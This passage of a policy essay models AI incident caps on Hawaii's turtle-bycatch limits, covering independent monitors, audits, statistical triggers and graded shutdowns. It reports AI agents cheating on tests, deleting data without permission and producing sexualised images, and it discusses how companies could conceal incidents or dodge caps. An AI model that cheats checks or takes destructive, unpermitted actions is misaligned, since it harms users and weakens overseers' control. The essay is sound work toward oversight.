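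A hard cap makes this worse because it makes each report costly. In the earlier example, a fleet with a cap of 17 has had 15 incidents with two months to go, and one more would raise the chance of closure from about 50% to about 81%. If a closure would cost an AI company $100 million, reporting that incident costs it about $31 million on average. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught hiding the incident, the penalty would have to exceed $310 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. The temptation is much smaller early in the year, when one more incident hardly changes the odds, so companies are most likely to hide incidents when an accurate count matters most.

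It is hard to tell from the fisheries evidence how much a cap increases concealment. Hawaii's crews were leaving turtles out of their logbooks a decade before any cap existed, so under-reporting can happen without a threat of closure. Some of those omissions may have been simple neglect. Full observer coverage began at the same time as the caps, so we can't see what captains would have reported under a cap without observers.

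Another problem with partial coverage is that a crew may fish more carefully while an observer is aboard. The Hawaiian data can't show how often that happened, because Gilman and colleagues compared 120 swordfish trips before the new rules with 164 afterwards, and all of them carried observers. If crews took extra care on the earlier trips, the true turtle catch rate before 2004 was higher than the study found, and the improvement was larger. The case for the new hooks would still hold, but the same behaviour would be a serious problem for an AI regulator that inspected a system only on days the company knew about in advance.

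The clearest AI case of incomplete reporting is Cruise. Besides giving California officials an incomplete account of the October 2023 crash, the company filed a federal report that omitted that its car had dragged the woman. In 2024 Cruise admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise was not subject to an incident cap, but the prospect of a single discretionary suspension and bad publicity was apparently enough to make it withhold the information.

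Voluntary reporting has problems even without a threat of closure. Dixon and Frase found that in American healthcare it missed incidents and produced records that nobody could compare. Aviation gets better information partly because investigators examine near misses under a no-blame principle, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. A cap works against that principle because it makes reports grounds for punishment.

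Two reporting channels would preserve some of the benefit. Staff could report near misses confidentially, for learning only, while the cap counted harms that met its definition. The rule would have to make clear that a harm meeting the definition still counts if it is reported confidentially. Otherwise companies would report everything confidentially.

### Checking the count

The best remedy is Hawaii's, where someone other than the operator counts the incidents. For AI, this would mean an independent monitor who has direct access to the logs, is appointed by the regulator, and cannot be dismissed by the company. Monitoring a boat requires a person on deck for weeks, but a computer can cheaply record everything an AI agent does, so complete coverage of a hosted system is technically feasible. Most of the expense would come from deciding which of those actions were incidents.

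Formal independence may not be enough to protect a monitor. Environment Hawaiʻi's *Longline Observer Reports Intimidation, Indifference to Protected Species by NMFS* gives an observer's account of a fisherman in another Hawaiian fishery who told an observer at gunpoint not to report contact with a marine mammal. The observer reported it anyway. By this account, the case ended without charges, observers stopped reporting violations under a new protocol, and the agency took that fishery's boats out of the programme. This is one person's account, but the risk is real. A monitor needs a regulator that will act on unwelcome reports. An AI company can also put pressure on a monitor without violence, such as by slowing access to data or holding out the prospect of a well-paid job.

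Random audits are a cheaper addition and a good way to catch a company that hides incidents, because auditors need to find only one hidden incident to prove concealment. They are a poor way to count incidents, since sampling is unreliable for rare events, as the drift gillnet fishery showed. Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of a system's logged tasks and recognise any incident they see. They would have about a 64% chance of catching a company that has hidden 20 incidents, but only about a 23% chance if it has hidden five. Audits therefore deter systematic concealment better than occasional concealment.

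Reading 5% of the tasks on a popular system would be an enormous job. Auditors could concentrate on the alerts that the company's own monitoring raised and its staff then dismissed, since those are the cases staff could have misjudged in the company's favour. A smaller random sample of everything else would show how much the monitoring misses. Auditors could work on the company's premises and take away only the totals, which would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it.

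Audits fail if the logs are missing, so the rule should treat a gap in the records as a reason to suspend the system. The 2013 gillnet rule took this approach when it kept boats without observers out of deep water. If a company can't produce its logs for a week, that week should not be counted as free of incidents.

Fines help only if they are large. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation by large developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies, and far below the $310 million in the example above.

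Penalizing concealment with extra counts toward the cap might work better. The rule could count each reported incident as one and each hidden incident that is discovered as several. If the company has a one in five chance of being caught, a hidden incident must count as more than five before hiding it adds more to the total, on average, than reporting it. This penalty stops working when the company is one incident short of the cap, because reporting the next incident would trigger the suspension anyway. The rule then needs a different penalty, such as a much longer suspension for a company that reached the cap and concealed it.

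Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit would miss, such as an instruction to stop looking for incidents. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess the most serious risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A cap would need wider protection, because the people who know about deleted databases or distressed users are often support staff, contractors or engineers at a customer's firm, and a law written for safety researchers may not cover them. Whistleblowers also tend to come forward late, after trying to raise the matter inside the company, so they are more useful for exposing a false count than for keeping an accurate one.

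If a regulator can adopt only some of these measures, it should start with complete logs that the company cannot alter and an outside body with the right to read them. Heavier fines and whistleblower protection help a good deal once those are in place, but without them they depend on someone happening to discover the incidents. Where neither the logs nor the access is available, as with models on private machines, a fixed incident limit would mainly reward operators who avoid learning about their own incidents.

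## Setting the number

Even a complete count of incidents can't trigger a suspension until someone chooses the limit. The final rule in the Federal Register set Hawaii's limit at 17 loggerheads because NMFS expected the reopened fishery to hook that many, not because that was how many the population could withstand losing.

### Where 17 came from

The main ingredients of the forecast appear in the rule that the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed in January 2004. The agency estimated that Hawaii's longline boats had hooked 418 loggerheads a year between 1994 and 1998. It meant to allow about half as many shallow sets as in those years. The new hooks and bait had cut loggerhead interactions by 92% in the Atlantic, which left 8%. Multiplying the three gives:

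418 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 16.7

NMFS's own calculation was probably more detailed, since the same sum gives 18 for leatherbacks and the limit was 16.

The forecast was shaky. Observers were on about 5% of sets, so the figure of 418 rested on roughly 20 sightings a year. The Atlantic trials had used almost 700 sets in 2001 and 2002, and NMFS admitted that nobody had thoroughly tested the hooks and bait in a commercial Pacific fishery. If the true reduction had been 84% instead of the 92% found in the trials, the same calculation would have given 33 turtles, about twice as many.

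The factor of a half was a policy choice. NMFS also considered allowing 3,179 sets a year instead of 2,120. The same calculation would then have given a limit of 25, although the number of losses the turtles could bear would have been the same.

The forecast of 17 loggerheads a year was fairly accurate once adjusted for the amount of fishing. The fleet averaged about 1,360 sets a year from 2005 to 2016, well below the ceiling, and scaling the forecast down to match gives 11 loggerheads a year. The actual average was about 10. But a cap applies to individual years, which were much harder to predict.

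### Expected, tolerable and detectable harm

A limit set at the expected harm will often stop an activity that is going as planned. If the fleet had used all its sets and the forecast had been perfect, it would have had about a 53% chance of reaching the limit of 17 loggerheads in a given year. The leatherback limit was also set at the forecast, so the chance of reaching at least one of the two limits was about 78%. The fishery closed less often than that, partly because the boats never used all the sets they were allowed.

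Setting a limit at tolerable harm would mean deciding how much loss is acceptable. NMFS considered this separately, but asked only whether the expected captures would appreciably reduce a species' chances of survival and recovery. It concluded that they would not, so the tolerable number was at least 17, and nobody worked out how much higher it might be.

The data on turtles may have been too poor to show how much harm the populations could tolerate. When the National Marine Fisheries Service revised the caps, it explained in the Federal Register (2020) that it had to model the populations from counts of nests. It also noted that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had advised against using models of this type to set limits on captures. Tolerable harm from AI is hard to calculate for a different reason. A regulator could count fairly precisely how many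 customers lose their files, but the acceptable number depends on how much people value the service.

A limit can also be set at the point where a change becomes detectable, but it matters a great deal which change the regulator is trying to detect. In NMFS's model, the fishery's effect on leatherbacks would first become detectable in about 2060. By then, only 24 nesting females would remain even without the fishery, and the fleet would be taking up to two adult females a year. NMFS pointed out that boats would probably catch fewer leatherbacks as the animals became rarer. Even so, a limit based on visible damage to the population would have taken effect far too late. A change in the incident rate shows up much sooner, so a cap should be designed to detect that.

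For an AI system, a drafter should estimate both how many incidents to expect and how many are tolerable. If the tolerable number is lower than the expected number, nobody should release the system. If it is much higher, a cap set there would let the system become far more dangerous before it was suspended, so the rule needs an earlier trigger at the point where people can detect that the system is getting worse.

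### How often chance alone reaches the cap

To find that point, a drafter has to know how much a count varies when nothing has changed. The usual starting point is the *Poisson model*, which describes events that happen independently and at a steady rate. It begins with the expected count:

expected count = incident rate × exposure

If the expected count is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is:

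P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k*.

A hypothetical AI agent commits one destructive act, such as deleting live data without permission, in every 10 million tasks. Customers give it 100 million tasks a month, so the expected count is 10. A rule suspends the agent if the count reaches 17 in a calendar month.

Adding up the formula for every count from 0 to 16 gives 0.973, so the chance of reaching 17 in a given month is about 2.7%. The chance of going a whole year without reaching 17 in any month is 0.973 to the twelfth power, or 0.72. An agent that performs exactly as expected would therefore be offline at some point in about 28% of years.

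The next table shows what happens to the monthly figure when something changes.

| What changes | Expected count in the records | Chance of reaching 17 in a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 2.7% |
| Use doubles | 20 | 78% |
| The incident rate doubles | 20 | 78% |
| The incident rate triples | 30 | 99.6% |
| The incident rate triples, but only a tenth of incidents are reported | 3 | About 2 in 100 million |

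The second and third rows are identical because a more popular agent and a more dangerous one can produce the same count. Abraham and colleagues warn of the same problem in public databases.

The last row is the most worrying, because the agent has become three times as dangerous and the cap will almost never stop it. If the regulator knew that companies reported only a tenth of incidents, it could lower the cap to 4, which an unchanged agent would reach in about 2% of months. But an agent with a tripled rate would then reach the cap in only 35% of months, compared with 99.6% under full reporting. A lower cap only partly makes up for underreporting, because with so few reported incidents it is harder to tell a real increase from chance.

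The drafter should decide how many false alarms are acceptable before choosing the cap. Raising the cap from 17 to 19 would cut the share of years with a suspension caused by chance from 28% to about 8%. But if the agent's incident rate doubled, it would reach the cap in 62% of months instead of 78%. The higher cap looks worthwhile if a suspension is very disruptive, but not if users can simply go back to the previous version.

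### When incidents come in clusters

These percentages are too optimistic, because real incidents are rarely independent. Hawaii's loggerhead catches weren't. From 2005 to 2016 the fleet caught 118 loggerheads on about 16 million hooks, or 0.0074 per thousand hooks. At that rate, it should have caught 3.6 on the 486,013 hooks it set in 2018, but it caught 33.

The comparison makes 2018 look somewhat worse than it was, because the boats fished only in the worst months for turtles that year. A closure also cut 2006 short, and at that year's catch rate, the hooks set in 2018 would have caught about 12 turtles. So the season explains a good part of the difference, but the 2018 catch rate was still nearly three times that of 2006, the nearest comparable year.

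Even without the jump in 2017 and 2018, the yearly counts vary too much for the Poisson model. For 2005 to 2016 their variance was nearly three times their mean, when the two should be about equal. The number of hooks set each year doesn't explain the excess, because comparing each count with the one expected for that many hooks raises the ratio to about 6.5. The main reason is 2006, when the fleet reached 17 loggerheads on about half the usual number of hooks. The fishery then closed, which stopped the count when it was on course to go higher. Closures also cut the counts short in 2011 and 2018. Anyone who sets a new cap using data collected under an old one will underestimate how many incidents can occur in a bad year.

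AI incidents probably cluster too. One faulty update can affect every customer at once, and a harmful prompt can spread through social media in an afternoon. Suppose the invented agent's monthly counts had a variance of three times the mean, as loggerhead counts did before 2017. Under the negative binomial model, a standard extension of Poisson for clustered data, the agent would have a 12% chance of reaching 17 incidents in a given month even if its safety didn't change, and a 79% chance of doing so in at least one month of a year. The cap would have to rise to 23 to bring the monthly chance back below 3%.

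Counting a cluster as one incident would solve the statistical problem but could hide the most serious failures, because a bad update that hits 500 customers would count the same as one that hits a single customer. It is better to keep counting each event and estimate the clustering from the first months of real data. Until that data exists, the cap is a guess, so the rule should set a date for reviewing it.

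### Totals and rates

Dividing the count by the number of tasks removes the effect of growth in use. A limit of 1.7 destructive acts per 10 million tasks would equal 17 acts at the agent's present level of use. If use doubled, the limit would equal 34 acts, and an agent no more dangerous than before would almost never reach it.

However, the effect of the same rate limit depends on how much an agent is used. An agent that handles 10 million tasks a month is expected to cause one incident a month and would exceed the limit with its second, which would happen by chance in 26% of months. An agent that handles a billion tasks a month would have to cause 170 incidents to reach the limit. Even if its rate rose by half, from 100 incidents a month to 150, it would reach the limit in only about 6% of months. The limit is therefore too strict for small companies and too lenient for large ones, unless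 its margin above the expected rate narrows as use grows.

Rates also depend on how the rule defines exposure. Hawaii's ceiling of 2,120 applied to sets, which vary in size, and NMFS had warned in its proposal that crews would have a reason to get the most out of each one. The average set had 825 hooks in 2005, 962 in 2009 and 1,157 in 2018, according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council. The average set therefore exposed turtles to 40% more hooks in 2018 than in 2005, though the ceiling can't be the whole explanation because sets kept growing after it ended. The size of an AI task is even easier to change. A company could lower its incident rate on paper by splitting each task into ten, or by adding millions of trivial ones. A better denominator for destructive acts would be the number of commands with permission to delete or overwrite something.

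The strongest argument for limiting the total is that a rate limit doesn't cap the total harm. If the agent's use grows a hundredfold, the agent can delete a hundred times as much data without breaking the rule, and no one will have decided that this was acceptable. But a fixed total penalizes a company for attracting customers, even if its agent is safer than whatever those customers used before. It also gives companies a reason to split one product into several, each with its own allowance.

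### Testing as the incidents arrive

Both kinds of limit compare a count with a number, either at the end of a period or when the count reaches that number. A *sequential test* checks after every incident whether the count is too far above what was expected by then. Vaccine safety monitors in the United States have used the maximised sequential probability ratio test because they want to catch a dangerous vaccine early, but running an ordinary statistical test every week would raise too many false alarms.

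The test uses the logarithm of a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability of the count so far if the rate has risen to whatever level fits the data best. The bottom is its probability if the rate hasn't changed. For Poisson counts this simplifies to:

LLR = E − C + C × ln(C / E)

*C* is the number of incidents so far, *E* is the number expected by now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If *C* is no higher than *E*, the LLR is zero. The monitor sounds the alarm when the LLR crosses a threshold, chosen to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period below a set level, usually 5%. For a year with 120 expected incidents, the threshold is about 4.

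Suppose that nine days into January the invented agent has caused 12 destructive acts, when 3 were expected:

LLR = 3 − 12 + 12 × ln(4) = −9 + 16.6 = 7.6

This is well above 4. The count is about 2,000 times more probable if the rate has quadrupled than if it hasn't changed. The test would stop the agent now, while a cap of 17 would leave it running for several more days. But if the agent reached 17 only on 31 January, when 10 were expected, the LLR would be 2.0. The cap would suspend the agent and the test would not. Leaving it running is probably right, since an unchanged agent reaches 17 fairly often.

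Because the test adds up all the evidence since the start, a long quiet period can hide a sudden deterioration. If the agent causes exactly the expected 100 incidents in ten months and its rate then doubles, the total after another month is 120 against an expected 110, and the LLR is only 0.4. The crude monthly cap would do better here, since a month with an expected 20 incidents has a 78% chance of reaching 17. Factories have long used a related method, the cumulative sum chart, which doesn't let past good performance offset later bad performance. A rule for AI could use that, or restart the test at set intervals.

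A sequential test needs an honest measure of exposure, as a rate limit does, and a reliable baseline, as tolerance-based monitoring does. Clustering raises its false-alarm rate, as it does with a cap. The test is also harder to explain than a number such as 17. A fishing crew can follow the turtle count from day to day, but few product managers could say how close their system was to an LLR of 4. The regulator could get around this by publishing a table showing how many incidents would trigger a stop at each level of use.

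### The case for using both

A sequential test and a fixed total work well together because the test responds when a system is getting worse and the total responds when the harm is getting too large. The test's threshold is set statistically, but the total has to come from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. The total should normally be well above the expected number of incidents, so that the count rarely reaches it by chance alone.

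For the invented agent, suppose the regulator decides that 30 destructive acts a month is the most society should tolerate. At present levels of use, an agent that gets no worse will practically never reach 30. If its use doubles, it will reach 30 in about 2% of months, which a company could probably accept. If its use triples, it will do so in 52% of months. Before growing that much, the company would have to make the agent safer or convince whoever can raise the limit that more harm is justified. Either outcome is better than letting total harm triple without anyone's approval.

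The regulator could also compromise between a fixed total and one that rises in proportion to use. If the cap grew with the square root of use, for example, a company that handled four times as many tasks would be allowed twice as many incidents. It would have to halve its incident rate to keep the same ratio of expected incidents to the cap. The square root is arbitrary, but it is reasonable to require a lower incident rate as use grows, because a company that has handled more tasks has also had more chances to find and fix its agent's faults.

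The original Hawaiian rule was a simple combination of this sort, because its ceiling on sets kept the fleet from reaching the turtle cap through unnoticed growth. It had no test for whether the rate had changed within the year.

### Incidents after the last one that counts

A system keeps causing harm after the incident that reaches the limit, until it is shut down. The expected size of this *overshoot* is the incident rate multiplied by the delay. The delay is the time the regulator takes to learn of an incident plus the time needed to shut the system down.

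The invented agent normally causes one incident every three days. If it took a day to report an incident and stop the agent, the expected overshoot would be a third of an incident, which hardly matters. But a cap is most likely to be needed when the rate has risen. At triple the usual rate, the expected overshoot would be one incident after a day's delay, seven after a week and 15 after the 15 days that several reporting laws allow. With a 15-day delay, the regulator would count the seventeenth incident when the true total was already about 32.

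Setting the trigger below the true maximum works only when delays are short. If the delay is one day and an agent's incident rate triples, a trigger of 14 would keep the total at or below 17 about 98% of the time. But an agent with its normal rate would also reach 14 in nearly 14% of months. If 17 is already the lowest trigger that avoids too many false alarms, the drafter should keep it and accept that the total may reach 20, as the loggerhead count did in 2019. With a delay of fifteen days, the trigger would have to be about 2 to keep the total near 17, and an agent with its normal rate reaches 2 almost every month.

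When harm happens very fast, even a short delay produces a large overshoot. At 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made about 110 more during the 35 seconds that OpenAI's system may need to halt a research model. A drafter should calculate the overshoot at the worst plausible rate before promising that harm will stay below a particular figure.

### Weighting by severity

Counting every incident as one makes sense only if the incidents are roughly equal in severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, suggests that incidents involving AI agents vary widely. The project collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from online forums and software bug trackers, and 622 of them involve destructive actions. A language model rated 41% of the reports as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as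 severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the events. If a cap of 17 incidents counted events like these equally, about seven of the 17 would have done no real damage.

The obvious remedy is to weight incidents by severity. If a negligible incident scored 0, a minor one 1, a significant one 5 and a severe one 25, the 121 severe reports in this collection would make up 40% of the total score. If significant and severe incidents scored 10 and 100 instead, the severe reports would make up 62%. A regulator couldn't determine from the data which set of weights is right, and companies would have good reason to argue about them.

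Weighting also makes the total much less stable. A plain count with a mean of 10 has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 3, which is 32% of the mean. With the first set of weights and the same mix of incidents, the score would average 21 and have a standard deviation of 16, or 77% of the mean. Relative to its mean, the score would vary about as much as a plain count that averaged fewer than two incidents. One severe event could exceed a normal month's score, so reaching the cap would depend mostly on whether such an event had happened.

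With a separate cap for each level of severity, drafters don't have to decide how many lost essays equal one hospital's lost records. Hawaii's limits work this way, with loggerheads and leatherbacks counted separately. The most severe level can have a cap of one. Drafters will still have to define the boundaries between levels, and companies will dispute cases close to them, but a disputed case will change one count by one instead of shifting the score by 20 points.

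### When the model changes

AI companies replace their models often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security start-up, lists three versions of Google's Gemini 4 dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If the count reset to zero with every new version, a company could avoid a monthly cap just by releasing updates. Suppose the invented agent's incident rate has tripled and the company updates it every week. Each version would have an expected count of 7, and only about one in a thousand would reach 17. Without the resets, the agent would almost certainly reach 17 within the month.

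The fixed total should therefore apply to the product and carry over through every change of model, much as Hawaii's cap applied to the fleet no matter which boats or captains were fishing. A sequential test should restart with each version, since it checks whether that version is worse than expected. Restarting also prevents a safe old model's record from hiding the faults of its replacement. A company that fixes a serious fault might reasonably complain that the old model's incidents still count toward the total, but those incidents did happen to its customers.

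Resetting the count on a fixed date causes a similar problem. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council dates the surge in loggerhead interactions to December 2017, so the 2018 count left out the first of them and stopped one short of the cap. A cap on any twelve consecutive months would almost certainly have closed the fishery before the court did. Similarly, a monthly reset could let an AI agent cause 12 incidents in the last ten days of one month and 12 in the first ten days of the next. A rolling period solves this, but it also makes reaching the cap by chance more likely, so the number should be slightly higher.

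A new version has no record of its own, so its first baseline has to come from the previous model or from tests. Tests give models equal exposure because every model faces the same tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of cheating, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In the results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The scenarios were built to reveal cheating, so these rates don't show how often either model harms anyone in ordinary use. A model that cheats a tenth as often could still cause more harm in total if people used it a hundred times as much or gave it access to more important files. Small differences between models may also be due to chance, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% with a range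 of uncertainty from 1.2% to 7.8%. Such tests have the same role here as the Atlantic trials had for Hawaii. A regulator could reasonably use them to set a stricter provisional cap for a model that does badly, then replace that cap once there are a few months of incident records for the new version.

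## Deciding what stops when the limit is reached

When the Hawaiian fleet reached its cap, every boat had to stop fishing for swordfish, including boats that had hooked no turtles. A careful crew could do little to prevent this. Suppose 35 boats, as many as fished in 2006, share a cap of 17 and together catch an average of 17 loggerheads a year. If one average crew avoided turtles completely, the chance of a closure would fall only from about 53% to 48%. That crew would pay all the costs of its caution, such as fuel to move to other grounds, while the other 34 boats would get most of the benefit.

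Turtle interactions were also unevenly spread across trips. In 2018, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of the fleet's loggerhead interactions, according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council. The fishery closed that May, and the next month the Council recommended a limit for each trip. Under the original plan, described in Environment Hawai‘i's *Council Tries to Keep Rogue Vessels From Closing Entire Swordfish Fishery*, a boat that hooked five loggerheads would have had to return to port for at least three days.

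### The 2020 trip limits

The rule that took effect in September 2020 ends a boat's trip at its fifth interaction with a loggerhead or its second with a leatherback. NMFS notifies the permit holder and the vessel operator, and the crew must immediately haul in the gear and return to port. The boat may not shallow-set for five days after it arrives. Since the fishing grounds are at least two or three days away, the boat loses at least seven to ten days of fishing. While it is in port, agency staff look for anything that might explain the interactions. NMFS also hoped that the ocean conditions that led to them might pass before the boat got back.

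A boat that reaches the limit for the same species twice in a calendar year may not shallow-set again that year. The next year, its season ends once it hooks five loggerheads or two leatherbacks, depending on which species' limit it reached twice. A boat that reaches the loggerhead limit on one trip and the leatherback limit on another does not face this penalty. The fleet-wide cap of 16 leatherbacks also applies.

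An average trip lasts 32 days, includes 16 sets and earns $58,310 after expenses but before wages. By the Council's estimate, a boat that reaches a limit on its first set loses $9,575 on the trip, while one that gets through five sets earns $8,528 and one that gets through ten earns $32,009. The penalty shrinks as the trip goes on, and a crew that has already caught four loggerheads when it starts its last planned set risks little more than five days in port. The heavier penalty for a second breach partly corrects this, because a breach on the last set counts as much as one on the first.

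### Penalising a trip or a boat

NMFS had first proposed limiting each boat to two leatherback and six loggerhead interactions a year. Environment Hawai‘i's *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles* describes the dispute that followed in April 2019. Ann Garrett of NMFS argued that a few boats did much of the harm. Five vessels accounted for 41% of leatherback interactions, and four for 40% of loggerhead interactions. Limits for each boat would put the burden on boats like these and let the others keep fishing.

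Steve Martell, one of the Council's scientific advisers, replied that a boat barred from swordfish could switch to tuna, which was equally profitable, so its captain would have little reason to avoid turtles. Being sent home mid-trip would hurt more. When Martell asked how NMFS had allowed for changes in crews' behaviour, Garrett said it hadn't, and had looked only at the number of turtles affected.

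The boat owner Roger Dang pointed out that a captain whose boat had used up its limit could take over another. The Council's analyst, Asuka Ishizaki, added that the boats with the most interactions had also set the most hooks. Some of them may have been no more careless than the rest, and an annual limit would have penalised them for fishing more, just as a raw count of incidents penalises an AI system for being popular. Boats differ less in how much they fish per trip than per year, so a trip limit is fairer in this respect.

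Garrett objected to trip limits mainly because the boats would go straight back out. The final rule addressed this by combining the Council's trip limits with NMFS's heavier penalty for a second breach. In September 2025 the Council's chair and executive director, Sword and Simonds (2025), asked NMFS to drop that penalty, which they called punitive. They noted that only one vessel had reached a limit twice in five years. This is a weak argument, because a penalty that boats almost never incur does the fleet little harm, and second breaches may be rare partly because the penalty deters them.

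### Testing the limits on past trips

Before the rule took effect, NMFS scientists tested several trip limits on the observer records for 2004 to 2019. They cut off each trip at the turtle that reached the limit and deleted any turtles hooked later. The table gives the results for loggerheads in the three worst years.

| Limit per trip | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (actual count) | 21 | 33 | 20 |
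| 5 | 18 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 19 |

The chosen limit of five would have ended only three of the 1,107 trips on record, but it would have reduced loggerhead interactions by 14% in 2017 and 30% in 2018. The simulation removes 13 interactions from those trips and leaves five on each, so they must have had 28 altogether, more than half the fleet's total for the two years.

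A limit of two would have prevented 31 interactions over the whole period but ended 35 trips. Twenty-four of those trips hooked exactly two loggerheads, so ending them early would have spared no turtles. The Council's choice of five looks sensible if the aim is to stop the few extreme trips with little disruption to the others. A limit of five would have had no effect in 2019, when no trip hooked five, and even in 2018 it would have left the total well above 17.

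The leatherback limit did much worse in the simulation. It would have ended ten trips and spared one turtle, because nine of the ten trips hooked exactly two. The ten trips hooked only 21 leatherbacks in total, so the 23 that Environment Hawai‘i reported as spared can't be right for a per-trip limit.

The simulation assumes that the limits would not have changed how crews fished. If captains had moved away after hooking a turtle early in a trip, the limits would have prevented more interactions than estimated. But a boat sent home early can start its next trip sooner, and if the fishery never closes, every boat has more time to hook turtles. The scientists had no data to estimate any of these effects.

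### Results since 2020

The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *SSLL Turtle Trip Interaction Limits Fishery Performance Review* (2024) covers the period up to the end of 2023, by which time one trip had reached the loggerhead limit and three had reached the leatherback limit. The Council judged the trip limits a success because the fishery had stayed open all year. But the fishery would probably have stayed open without them. Once NMFS had removed the loggerhead cap, only the leatherback cap could close the fishery automatically, and NMFS recorded no more than 11 leatherbacks in any of those years.

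Only a fleet limit can control the total number of turtles hooked, although trip limits can restrain the worst trips. In 2023 the fleet hooked 49 loggerheads, the most in any year since it reopened. NMFS had put the chance of more than 36 in a year at under 5%. The number per hook was lower than in 2018 and 2019, so the record came more from a longer season than from unusually dangerous fishing. Still, only one trip that year reached the limit of five. Boats made 103 trips in 2022 and 2023, or about 50 a year. At that rate, the fleet could hook four loggerheads on every trip, about 200 a year, without any boat having to stop.

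It is also unclear whether crews have become more careful. The review found no significant change in how far boats moved after hooking a turtle. Nine trips in 2022 and 2023 hooked three or more loggerheads. On four of them, the boat may have moved away in response. Three may have ended early, though bad weather or poor catches could be the reason. Comparisons with earlier years are weak because closures cut short the 2018 and 2019 seasons.

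### Choosing what to stop in an AI system

Stopping a boat with a reckless captain largely stops the problem, because other boats have different captains, who may choose different waters and react differently to a hooked turtle. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so cutting off one customer's access to a faulty model leaves every other customer with the same fault.

But copies of a model don't all behave alike, because customers give them different instructions, tools and data. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, even if its weights are faulty. What a rule stops therefore has to depend on the fault that the incidents share.

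| What stops | Shared fault that this contains | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's access | That customer's misuse or careless setup | Any fault in the model itself |
| One feature or tool permission | A dangerous ability, such as deleting data without confirmation | Harm by other routes |
| One model version | A fault introduced by training or an update | Faults in older versions or in the surrounding software |
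| One company's service | Weak safeguards or monitoring across its products | The same weakness at other companies |
| All similar systems | A weakness common to many models, such as a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards | Copies on private machines |

Limits on individual customers would miss a fault whose incidents are spread thinly among them. Suppose a faulty version causes 20 incidents in a month among 1,000 customers who use it equally. If each customer had a limit of two, the chance that any of them reached it would be only about 18%. The fleet's 49 loggerheads in 2023 were a similar case. Customer limits also share the weakness Dang saw in boat limits, because a customer who loses one account may open another.

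The company should therefore set a limit for each customer as well as for the whole product, and it can use the incidents to help decide what to stop. If 15 of 17 incidents came from one customer, suspending that customer would probably be enough. If 16 of the 17 involved the same tool permission, the company should withdraw that permission from everyone. It can find such a pattern in its logs within minutes, long before anyone has found the cause. If no customer, feature or version accounts for most of the incidents, the company should stop the whole service.

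Removing a permission is often the best choice for agents, because an agent that can't delete live data can still write code and answer questions. The Council considered a comparable measure for turtles, closing only the patches of ocean where boats were hooking them. It rejected the idea because those patches shift from day to day, NMFS would have had to announce each closure in advance, and the boats might have moved somewhere worse. A software permission, by contrast, has a fixed boundary, and a company can withdraw it from every customer at once.

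Stopping all similar systems repeats the main problem with the fleet-wide closure, since careful companies would have to stop their systems because of a careless company's incidents. It makes sense only when there is evidence that the systems share the same fault. A regulator that only suspects a shared fault could instead give the other companies a few days to test for it and report what they find.

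### Error budgets

Many software companies already have a rule that limits failure without switching anything off. An *error budget*, an idea that Google's engineers popularised, is the amount of failure that a service may have before its team must change how it works. If the target is for the service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of the time. In a month of 30 days, that is:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

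A half-hour outage on the fifth of the month leaves about 13 minutes of downtime in that month's budget. While budget remains, the team may release new features, even though changes to software often break it. Once the budget is gone, the usual policy is to freeze new releases, except urgent repairs, until the service is meeting its target again.

The service keeps running during the freeze because the budget limits downtime, and shutting the service down would add to it. But if the agent is deleting customers' files, switching it off does prevent more deletions. Freezing the next version won't protect the files from the version already in use, and may delay a fix if the policy makes no exception for fixes.

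A freeze is more useful when total harm has risen only because a system has grown. The company could keep serving existing customers, but it could not add new customers or give the agent new permissions until it had lowered the incident rate. This would hold the harm roughly steady without cutting anyone off.

The usual targets are far too loose for serious harm. For the agent in the earlier examples, which handles 100 million tasks a month, a target of 99.9% would allow 100,000 failures. A maximum of 30 destructive acts amounts to a target of 99.99997%. Error budgets also encourage teams to use up their remaining allowance of failures, on the theory that a service that never fails is probably improving too slowly. That is reasonable for brief outages, but no company should accept more deleted databases just because it is still under its limit.

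### A graded response

A rule can have several limits, each with its own automatic consequence. The table applies such a rule to the same agent, which normally causes ten destructive acts a month.

| Count in a month | What happens | Chance at the normal rate | Chance if the rate doubles | Chance if the rate triples |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | Alert: the company tells the regulator and searches for a common cause | 14% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
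| 17 | Restrict: the agent needs a person's confirmation before it deletes anything | 2.7% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 20 | Fall back: an earlier model replaces the current one | 0.3% | 53% | 98% |
| 30 | Full stop | Almost none | 2% | 52% |

These chances are correct only if incidents are independent and the earlier steps do nothing to reduce the number of incidents. Neither condition is realistic. If incidents cluster, false alarms would be more common, and if an earlier restriction works, the later steps would be much rarer.

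The main advantage is that the rule can take effect early without doing much damage if it is wrong. A false alert wastes some staff time, so the limit for an alert can be low. The limit for the full stop can be high because other measures are already in force by then. Staff should be free to move to a stricter step sooner, but not to skip a step that the count requires. A sufficiently serious incident should trigger the full stop immediately.

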